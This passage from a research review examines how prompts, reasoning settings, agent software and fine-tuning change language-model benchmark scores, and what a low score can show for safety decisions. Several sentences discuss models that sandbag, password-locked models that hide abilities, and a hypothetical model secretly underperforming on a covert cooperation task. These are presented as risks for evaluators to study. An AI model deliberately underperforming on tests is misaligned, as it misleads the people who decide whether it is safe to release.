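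Switching off the thinking phase mattered much more. GPT-5's errors rose from 12 to 47 and Claude's from 22 to 48. These figures may understate how much reasoning helps, because a model with its thinking phase off can still reason in its visible response.

The results for the two small models are less precise, but they conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings. DeepSeek 7B lost between 2.8 and 6.6 points on Wang and colleagues' four benchmarks with the direct-answer prompt, but only 0.1 with Ku's letter-only prompt. Ku's test had 1,037 questions, which should have been enough to detect a 5-point loss. The prompts may explain the difference, since Ku restricted only the answer, while Wang and colleagues also told the model not to reflect. The subject could also explain it, since LSAT questions involve no calculation.

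Ku's smaller test shows the risk of relying on a few questions. On its 77 questions, DeepSeek Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a significant difference. The gap disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

### Do instructions reach the reasoning?

A strategy prompt can change how a reasoning model thinks only if the model follows the prompt in its reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu et al., 2025) tested whether six open-weight models do this, using 300 questions from benchmarks including GSM8K, the AIME and GPQA Diamond. Each question came with one of six simple instructions, such as to use a certain language, avoid commas or stay under a word limit. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer, but only 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning.

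The word-limit result is most relevant to attempts to shorten reasoning. Kwon and colleagues set each limit so that 20% of a model's reasoning traces would meet it without any instruction. A compliance rate of 20% therefore means the instruction had no effect. Evaluators testing strategy prompts need a similar baseline, which is how often the model uses the strategy without being told to.

Models can also apply an instruction about their reasoning to the visible answer instead. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) asked open-weight models to begin their reasoning on GPQA questions with a particular sentence. Only two models did so more than half the time, and some put the sentence at the start of the visible answer. A model told to verify its work might likewise add a short check to its answer without changing the reasoning that produced it.

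None of these tests used a reasoning strategy as the instruction. Models may follow strategy prompts more often, because asking a model to check its work doesn't go against its training the way asking it to reason in capital letters does. On Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, for example, naming a strategy made the models use it more often.

Following instructions more closely can also lower a model's accuracy. On the mathematics benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), the best model followed every instruction on only about half of the questions. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved compliance but lowered accuracy. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) sets out to explain why models have so little control over their written reasoning, which is still an open problem.

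### How much reasoning to allow

An evaluator can change the amount of reasoning more reliably through the model's settings than through the prompt. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, gave Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek Llama 8B budgets of up to 24,000 reasoning tokens on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Averaging their six scores for each budget gives the following:

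| Reasoning tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% |
| 2,000 | 38.9% |
| 8,000 | 47.8% |
| 12,000 | 51.7% |
| 20,000 | 54.4% |
| 24,000 | 52.2% |

The first 2,000 tokens of the budget added almost 22 points, and the last 12,000 added almost nothing. With the reasoning mode off, asking the model to criticize and revise its answer raised the average by only 3.3 points. The paper describes the budget as a minimum, which the researchers enforced by adding "Wait" when a model stopped early. The budget probably acted as a maximum too, since Qwen3-8B scored only 46.7% on AIME 2024 with a budget of 2,000 tokens, compared with 76.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

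Dividing the tokens among several responses had a less certain effect. With 24,000 tokens in total, one long response averaged 52.2%, a vote among three shorter ones 54.4%, and one round of reflection 51.1%. The model did best, at 58.3%, when it combined three attempts into a final answer. But that is only 11 more correct answers out of 180 than with the single long response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

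A reasoning model's longest responses to a question can be less accurate than its shorter ones. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses per question from each of four open-weight reasoning models and compared the accuracy of the shortest, a random and the longest response. On three mathematics competitions, the full-size DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 83.3% with its shortest responses, 78.2% with random ones and 58.9% with its longest. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 75.8%, 76.2% and 63.1%.

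This doesn't contradict the gains from larger budgets. A model may write more because an attempt has gone wrong, and then stopping it early wouldn't produce the right answer. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning. For an evaluator, the main risk is a limit that cuts off useful work. DeepSeek-R1-0528's longest responses to GPQA questions averaged about 18,000 reasoning tokens, more than the 16,384 that Wang and colleagues allowed for the whole response. A limit that low would cut off some responses, although many of those would have been wrong anyway.

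### What current models allow

Developers of the strongest models often don't let evaluators switch reasoning off. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and documentation from Google Cloud.

| Developer | Reasoning always on | Evaluator can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 and, for tasks without tools, Sonnet 5.5; neither at the two highest effort levels |
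| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by setting its token budget to zero |

TrustList, a software directory, lists the same restriction for OpenAI's newest flagship model in its entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's rules for Gemini 3 may not apply to Gemini 4. Gemini 3 Flash has a "minimal" setting, but according to Google's Gemini developer guide, it doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off.

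When a model's reasoning can't be switched off, a direct-answer prompt can't provide a no-reasoning baseline. The prompt may only shorten the visible answer. Forcing an answer, as Ariel and colleagues did with Qwen4-Max, doesn't solve the problem, because their method requires switching the reasoning mode off first.

Most of these models instead have an effort setting, which ranges from "low" to "max" on GPT-6 Astra. The setting doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude also adjusts whether and how much it reasons for each request. A strategy prompt could therefore change a score by making the model reason for longer or not at all, even at the same effort level.

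Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, so evaluators can't check this by reading it in full. They can compare token counts, since the billed total includes the hidden reasoning. Some Claude models may also refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer. A chain-of-thought prompt that triggers refusals would lower the score for a reason unrelated to ability.

Default settings can also make a comparison between models unfair. If a request doesn't specify a thinking setting, Claude Opus 4.8 answers with thinking off and Claude Opus 5 with it on. An evaluator who changed only the model's name would measure the effect of thinking as well as the difference between the models.

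### From small open models to the strongest ones

Extra instructions to reason have brought little benefit in tests, and this probably holds for the strongest models of late 2026 too. The tested models varied widely in size, and o3 Mini even scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro when prompted to reason. Models that already check their work and explore alternatives because of their training have little to gain from such an instruction.

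It is less clear whether instructions that lowered accuracy in earlier models still do so in models trained to reason. Claude Opus 4.6 solved seven fewer of 80 competition problems when asked for several distinct solutions, so strong models may still be affected. The losses Wang and colleagues measured with direct answering may be smaller in models that keep reasoning regardless of the prompt, or larger if newer models follow instructions better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at following instructions in general than its earlier models. If that extends to hidden reasoning, telling the model not to check its work might stop it from checking.

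No published study seems to have compared prompts for direct answering, reflection and exploration with a default prompt on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. There also seems to be no test of whether these prompts matter more at low effort, when a model may check its work less by default. A useful experiment would run each prompt at several effort levels on questions the models still often miss, and record accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens. If a prompt raised accuracy only by making the model reason longer, a higher effort setting might bring the same gain.

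## What can a capability evaluation conclude from a score under one prompt?

A success shows that a model can do a task, unless the answer was memorized, guessed or scored incorrectly. A model that fails may still be able to do the task under other conditions. This matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe to release.

### What a failure rules out

Repeating a test with the same prompt gives only limited reassurance. Suppose that a model fails a task in 25 independent attempts. A model with success rate *p* would do this with probability

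(1 − p)²⁵

which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 11%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate with this prompt is below 11%. A hundred failures would bring the limit down to 3%, but neither limit applies to any other prompt.

Even a very low success rate can matter. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row, but a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. For some tasks, such as breaking into a computer, the user can easily tell which attempt worked.

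An AI agent can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as meeting a CAPTCHA or reaching a limit on requests (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). Grading errors can also hide successes. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on it under automatic grading, then 95% after the team that runs the leaderboard corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task (team's December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). These errors had been much harder to notice when the best agents scored about 20%.

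### When a low score is an argument for safety

Some developers decide in advance which capabilities, such as helping people with basic training to create biological weapons, would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how these developers connect test results to decisions about development and release. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that safety arguments often assume that a model can't do serious harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. A weak prompt, which makes a model look less useful than it is on an ordinary benchmark, makes it look safer than it is on a test of dangerous capabilities.

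Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. With Naptime's new agent software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The improvement took much more than a change of wording, but the 5% score was still far below what the model could do.

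A developer's test result is therefore a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish it as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. A list of methods isn't enough to show that the testing was thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because the developer's framework named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools but didn't show that these would match a likely attacker's efforts.

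*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in an evaluation create uncertainty but don't show that the model has a dangerous hidden capability.

### Three questions that need different prompts

The right prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Suitable prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do at best? | The best one found in a thorough search | May tell little about ordinary use |
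| What will a typical user get? | The prompts, settings and software that users actually have | Misses what a skilled user could achieve |
| How does the model compare with others? | The same for every model | May suit one model better than another |

The strongest argument for measuring maximum capability is that it gives early warning. Kapoor and colleagues argue that abilities which now appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. The test cost about $1,000, so repeating it hundreds of times would be impractical, but app stores could learn from even one success that automated submissions were coming.

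To measure maximum capability, an evaluator has to decide which failures to fix. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, recommends fixing failures that are easy to correct and unrelated to underlying ability. For example, an agent may submit its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. If an agent instead checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, METR calls the problem a tradeoff, because a fix for one task may cause failures on others. An instruction to verify can therefore correct the first problem and cause the second. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it hasn't tested.

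To measure a model's performance in typical use, the evaluator should test it under the conditions that users will have. If most customers of a tutoring service type in a question with no strategy prompt, the evaluator should use the default prompt, even if the score understates what the model could do. A score obtained after a long search for the best prompt wouldn't reflect the service those customers receive. If the product adds its own instructions to each question, the test should include them.

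Fixed conditions are most useful for tracking progress over time. If the prompt and software changed with every new model, a higher score could come from the prompt, the software or the model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's standard agent software misses much of the recent progress, which came from products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

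METR (2026) tested this objection by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Neither product was significantly better than METR's standard software. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code outperformed the standard software in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%.

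On CORE-Bench, however, the choice of software reversed the ranking of two models. With the benchmark's standard software, Claude Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5, 51% to 42%. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 won, 78% to 42%. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a score of 33% with a general-purpose agent.

### Can any evaluation set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. An evaluator can try only some of the possible prompts, tools and other methods. Leaving aside chance variation,

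best score among methods tested ≤ best score among all possible methods

Testing another method can raise the best score found but can't lower it, and the results don't show how far that score is from the best the model could reach. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when the search for better methods is complete. They add that a model may learn a missing skill from information in its prompt, so it might succeed at a dangerous task even if it narrowly fails tests of every part.

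A release decision may not require such a general limit. If the concern is misuse by people, evaluators need to know only what those people could get the model to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model before release. If the contractors outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model and are more skilled, their failure is meaningful evidence that the terrorists would fail too.

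Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough. They also consider it inadequate for an AI system that acts on its own, since such a system might use abilities that no human tester had found. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test.

Test scores alone cannot prove an upper bound on a model's capability. Evaluators can still support a narrower conclusion by adding a safety margin, fine-tuning the model, or forecasting how much elicitation will improve, but each of these needs evidence beyond a score under one prompt.

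### How large should a safety margin be?

A safety margin allows for improvements that the evaluator didn't find. The model passes only if

measured score + margin < danger threshold

Suppose the danger threshold is 60% and a model must score at least 20 points below it to pass. A model that scores 30% passes. If new agent software later adds 36 points, as Claude Code did for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, the model reaches 66%, so the 20-point margin was too small.

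To choose a margin, evaluators need to know how much models usually gain after their initial training. Davidson (2023) calls the techniques that produce these gains "post-training enhancements". They include "think step-by-step" prompts, web browsing, fine-tuning and agent software.

METR (2024) measured some of these gains on 195 tasks, including programming, security and question answering. In a simple agent program, the original pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR calculated a gain of 26 percentage points from the unrounded rates, about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most advanced agent.

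METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adjusting the prompts, adding tools and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model that its developer has already trained well for this kind of work. It was much easier to make the agent worse. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. The strategy prompts that Wang and colleagues tested also produced clearer losses than gains.

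Later experiments have found larger effects from agent software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three agent designs using five models with their reasoning modes off. GAIA's tasks require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of two levels, scores under the best and worst designs differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on the software.

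The 28-point figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the figure to 14 points. One of the three designs also had different tools from the others, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

The table compares some of these effects with the effects of prompts, reasoning modes and model size.

| What changed | Model and test | Difference in points |
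|---|---|---|
| Default prompt to the most helpful strategy prompt | DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | +3.4 (not significant) |
| Default prompt to direct answering | Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | −11.6 |
| Direct answering to "Think step by step." | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPQA Diamond | +13.5 |
| Reasoning mode off to on | Claude Opus 4.5, AIME | +18.5 |
| Smaller to larger model | gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, AIMO 3 | +17 |
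| METR's prompts, tools and action selection | GPT-4, agent tasks | +8 (not significant) |
| OpenAI's post-training | GPT-4, agent tasks | +26 |
| Worst to best agent design | Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | +28 |
| Standard agent software to Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | +36 |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't give an exact ranking. Agent software also matters more on tasks that require tools than on ordinary exam questions. But a margin based only on strategy prompts would be too small for a model whose users can add tools.

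Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from leaderboard results for 18 models. After they accounted for cost and benchmark, the choice of agent software explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. Much of their data comes from comparisons between specialized software and one general-purpose agent, so a different baseline could change the result.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

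Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a prompt doesn't, because it adjusts the model's weights to improve its performance on the task. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tested this on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Some were password-locked, so they showed the ability only when the prompt contained a password. Others were locked with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which made the hidden abilities harder to bring out.

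The evaluators knew the abilities were present, so they could tell when a method missed one. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability in both kinds of model. On a code-generation task, prompting failed with the new kind of model, and only fine-tuning worked. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and their results suggest combining methods also helps.

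The code-generation result is direct evidence that a model can have an ability that a serious attempt at prompting doesn't reveal. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers had trained these models to hide their abilities. Prompts that work on multiple-choice questions may not work on tasks that require a long answer.

Fine-tuning a model to test its abilities may teach it a new skill instead of revealing an existing one, in which case the score no longer describes the original weights. Fine-tuning can also miss abilities. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical developer who trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only on one of the test tasks, such as secretly cooperating with other AI systems, the training may never correct it. Training on human examples can also understate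 a model's ability if its best strategy is one that no person would think of.

### Forecasting better elicitation

Evaluators can also try to predict how much elicitation will improve, then retest the model later to check. Redwood Research recommends retesting as software and training methods advance. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model, because once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it if a later test shows a dangerous ability.

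The forecasts are still uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found too little data over time to say how fast agent software has improved or how much more it could improve. METR's guidelines suggest checking a forecast by asking another team to beat the original score, or by comparing the projected performance with what the model later achieves.

Evaluators also use evidence other than scores. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development over the next six months would pose low risk for the threats it studied if trends held. It based this judgment on an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon, the model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation. METR still couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

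### Scores that are too high

An evaluator who tries hard to avoid underestimating a model may overestimate it. One cause is overfitting, where a prompt or agent is tuned too closely to the practice tasks and does worse on new ones. In its guidelines, METR treats a much higher score on practice tasks than on test tasks as a warning sign. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar warning about software designed for a single benchmark.

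A score can also be accurate as a measure of maximum capability but too high as a prediction of performance in ordinary use. METR's guidelines let evaluators fix an easily corrected failure during the test, or count the attempt as a success. This is reasonable for measuring what a determined user could achieve, but most users would see the failure.

A single impressive result is especially poor evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its only attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates for a given cost or number of attempts alongside the best result.

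Some prompt changes raise a benchmark score while making a model less useful. Kapoor and colleagues note that always guessing can improve accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but harm clinical decisions, where a wrong guess may be worse than no answer. An evaluator who picks the prompt that gives the highest exam score could easily end up with one that encourages guessing.

### What published evaluations leave out

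Readers can't judge what a low score means if the paper doesn't describe the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and obtained the full text of about a quarter. Of the 524 full-text papers on models with reasoning abilities, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether reasoning was on. Of all the full-text papers, 71.9% described their prompting strategy.

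Many papers also stated their conclusions in terms of AI in general rather than the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts did this. A doctor or policymaker can then take one model's failure with its reasoning off to mean that AI can't do the task.

The models were often out of date too. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's strongest model with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

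The size of the gap depends on when the models were tested, which most papers don't state. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

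The 10.45 points that Gringras and Salahshoor call a "publication elicitation gap" are the difference between two models' scores on an index. The difference would be the same if every paper had used the best possible prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of poor prompts. The figures on disclosure don't measure prompt quality either, because a paper can fully describe a poor prompt or omit a good one.

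The audit also doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models or better settings. They found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far the tested models were behind the frontier. If outdated models were the main reason for negative findings, we would expect the models in the negative papers to be further behind.

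## How can evaluators guard against sensitivity to the strategy prompt?

The most direct safeguard is to test a model with several strategy prompts on the same questions and publish all the scores. The evaluator has to choose the prompts before seeing any results. The benchmark also needs enough questions to tell a real effect from chance, and many popular ones are too small.

### A test protocol

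1. State the purpose. Measuring maximum capability, predicting typical use and comparing models call for different prompts and different summaries of the scores.
2. Choose a small set of strategy prompts in advance, including the default. One prompt each for direct answering, reflection and exploration is a reasonable addition. Record the exact wording, the reasoning mode and effort level, the limit on response length and the scoring rule.
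3. Try the prompts on development questions, which don't count toward the final score. Read some of the responses and fix any problem unrelated to reasoning, such as answers that the scoring program can't find.
4. Check whether the model followed each prompt by comparing how often it used the strategy with and without the instruction. If the reasoning is hidden, compare token counts.
5. Pick a prompt by a rule set beforehand, such as the highest accuracy on the development questions, with ties going to the default.
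6. Score the prompts once, on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.
7. Report the result for every strategy, including those that did badly, with the number of tokens and the cost.

Using fresh questions in step 6 removes the false gain that comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide called *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* lists tuning on the test questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

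The guide also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments before collecting data. It advises evaluators to compare their early results with published scores, because a company that hosts a model may run it in a degraded form. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Step 4 helps explain a null result, which may only mean that the model ignored the instruction. To measure accuracy without written reasoning, the evaluator has to force the model to answer directly, because the model may not comply with a prompt that only asks it to.

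### The protocol on GPQA Diamond

With four strategies and eight responses to each of the 198 questions, the evaluator needs

198 × 4 × 8 = 6,336 responses

At an average of 5,000 tokens per response and $10 per million tokens, the whole test costs about $320. The number of questions is a bigger problem than the cost.

As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for initial experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, that could mean 4 questions for experiments, 144 for tuning and 50 for the final score. At 80% accuracy with one response per question, the standard error is 2.8 points on all 198 questions but 5.7 points on 50. The final score would be too imprecise to show most of the prompt effects researchers have measured.

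There are three ways to lose less precision:

- **Use fewer questions for tuning.** The Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator who is only choosing among four fixed prompts has much less to tune than one who is rewriting prompts repeatedly, and could keep most of the questions for the final score.
- **Tune on related questions.** GPQA's main set has 250 questions outside the Diamond subset. The evaluator can choose a prompt on those and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final score. The other questions passed a less strict check, so the best prompt for them may not be the best for Diamond.
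- **Rotate the questions.** The evaluator divides the 198 questions into five groups, chooses the best prompt on four groups and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the fifth once. Every question counts toward the final score, but different groups may end up with different prompts. The result therefore measures the method of choosing a prompt, and it is valid only if nobody rewrites the prompts along the way.

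Any split of the questions should keep the mix of subjects similar in each part. In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes tests of 22 models in which GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were harder than its physics and biology questions. If a random split put more chemistry questions in one part, the scores on the two parts would differ for that reason alone.

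### How many questions does a comparison need?

When two prompts are tested on the same questions, only the questions where one prompt succeeds and the other fails can show which is better. Let *q* be the share of such questions and *d* the true difference in accuracy. With one response per question and prompt, the number of questions needed is about

N = [1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²)]² / d²

The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%.

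Suppose that the prompts disagree on 15% of questions and one is five points better. It then succeeds alone on 10% of questions and the other succeeds alone on 5%. The formula gives

N = [1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475]² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

This is almost 16 years of AIME papers. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 1,900 questions.

A single AIME has only 30 questions, so the test is very unlikely to detect a difference between prompts. If the two prompts produce different results on 15% of the questions, that is four or five questions. Even if the same prompt did better on all five, a split that uneven would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, which doesn't meet the 5% threshold.

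The table shows the smallest difference that each benchmark can detect with 80% power if the prompts disagree on 15% of questions.

| Questions | Number | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | None |
| A quarter of GPQA Diamond | 50 | About 15 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 1.0 point |

With 50 questions, the test has enough power only if nearly every disagreement favours the same prompt.

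The evaluator can estimate *q* from the development questions. Based on earlier studies, 15% seems realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 got different results under two prompts on 9 of 80 competition problems (11%). In the syllogism study, adding examples changed whether the answer was right in about 20% of cases. If the prompts disagree on 30% of questions, detecting a five-point difference takes about 940 questions, twice as many as at 15%.

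Testing more prompts also requires more questions. An evaluator who compares three strategies with the default has three chances to mistake noise for a real difference. Dividing the 5% risk of this error equally among the comparisons raises the number of questions from about 470 to about 625.

### What repeated responses can and can't fix

Repeated responses average out chance in the model's responses but not the luck in the choice of questions. If *K* is the number of responses per question under each prompt, the variance of the measured difference between two prompts is

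(B + W/K) / N

Here *W* is the variance from chance in single responses, and *B* is the variance between questions in the prompt's true effect. *B* is large if the prompt helps a lot on some questions and hurts on others.

In the example above, the two parts add up to 0.1475. Suppose *W* is 0.12 and *B* is 0.0275. Eight responses per question would then reduce the number of questions needed from about 470 to about 133. Even with unlimited responses, the evaluator would need about 86 questions, so the 30 in one AIME would be too few.

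How much this matters depends on what the score is supposed to describe. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been included. For benchmark accuracy, *B* drops out of the formula because the questions are no longer treated as a sample from a larger set. With the numbers above and eight responses to each GPQA Diamond question, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.5 points for generalized accuracy.

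A claim that a prompt makes a model better at science is about generalized accuracy, and it needs more evidence than a claim about benchmark accuracy, such as which prompt scores higher on GPQA Diamond. NIST notes that two models can even differ significantly in generalized accuracy but not in benchmark accuracy.

### Separating questions, prompts and chance

Keller and colleagues analyse benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. It often gives narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

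The method divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied more between questions but less when the same question was repeated. This suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should spend more on extra questions for the table task and more on repeated responses for the logic task.

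NIST's division has no separate part for the prompt, but an evaluator who tests several prompts can add one:

log-odds of a right answer = average + question + prompt + (question × prompt)

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate effects be added. The question term measures how easy the question is. The prompt term is the prompt's average effect, and the last term shows whether the prompt works better on some questions than others. The remaining variation is due to chance in the model's responses.

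Estimating the last term requires several responses per question and prompt. With only one, an evaluator can't tell whether the prompt suits the question or the model got a lucky answer. Eight responses make it possible to separate the two explanations, though not very precisely for any single question.

An evaluator who tests four strategy prompts should estimate a separate effect for each and draw conclusions only about those four. To estimate how much wording matters in general, the evaluator needs a larger sample of wordings. For example, the evaluator could test twenty versions of an instruction to reflect and treat wording as another source of random variation in the statistical model.

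### How to summarize several scores

An evaluator who has tested four prompts may still need to report one number, and which one they choose can change the ranking of models, as it does in Wang and colleagues' AIME 2024 results for two small models. All figures are percentages except the range, which is in points.

| Summary | Nemotron 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 53.3 | 48.3 |
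| Mean of the four prompts | 49.4 | 47.5 |
| Highest score | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Lowest score | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Range | 13.3 | 6.7 |

Nemotron leads on every summary except the lowest score, though the gaps are small enough to be noise.

The mean across prompts is the least noisy summary, but it depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. A second direct-answer prompt would probably lower the mean for both models while providing no new information about them. The mean is most informative when the prompts represent what users write and the evaluator gives common kinds of prompt more weight.

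The range of scores across prompts is a useful warning sign, but chance inflates it. If four prompts had the same effect, their highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 2.1 standard errors on average. That is about 6.5 points with the run-to-run variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek on AIME 2024, so DeepSeek's range of 6.7 points is no evidence of sensitivity to the prompt. The expected range also grows with the number of prompts, to about 4.3 standard errors with 40. A range is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts and the standard error.

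When an evaluator compares several prompts, luck raises the highest score and lowers the lowest. The evaluator should therefore use development questions to identify the best or worst prompt, then report that prompt's score on questions that weren't used to choose it.

| Purpose | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Maximum capability | The best prompt, scored on unused questions |
| Typical use | The mean, weighted by how often users write each kind of prompt |
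| Performance that users can count on | The worst plausible prompt, scored on unused questions |
| Comparison of models | Every model's score under every prompt, noting any change of order |
| Check for sensitivity | The range, with the range expected from chance |

The Network recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. "Worst case" can be misleading because it means the lowest score when the risk is that a medical chatbot fails a patient, but the highest score when the risk is that a model helps someone build a weapon.

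### Testing many wordings cheaply

Evaluators who test only one wording of each strategy can't tell whether a result comes from the strategy or the wording. Testing 40 wordings on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions would take 7,920 responses, even with only one response per question for each wording. Two methods reduce the number of responses needed.

The first is to give each wording a random selection of the questions. With 20 questions for each of the 40 wordings, the test needs only 800 responses. The score for a single wording is very imprecise, with a standard error of up to 11 points, but the average over all the wordings has a standard error of less than 2 points as a measure of accuracy on these questions. A mixed model improves the estimates for single wordings because it can adjust for some wordings getting easier questions than others. This method suits an evaluator who wants to know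 the average effect of a strategy or how much the wording matters, but it is much less useful for finding the best wording.

The second method is to drop poor prompts early. Suppose that an evaluator starts with 16 wordings:

1. All 16 wordings get 25 development questions.
2. The best 8 get 50 more.
3. The best 4 get another 100.

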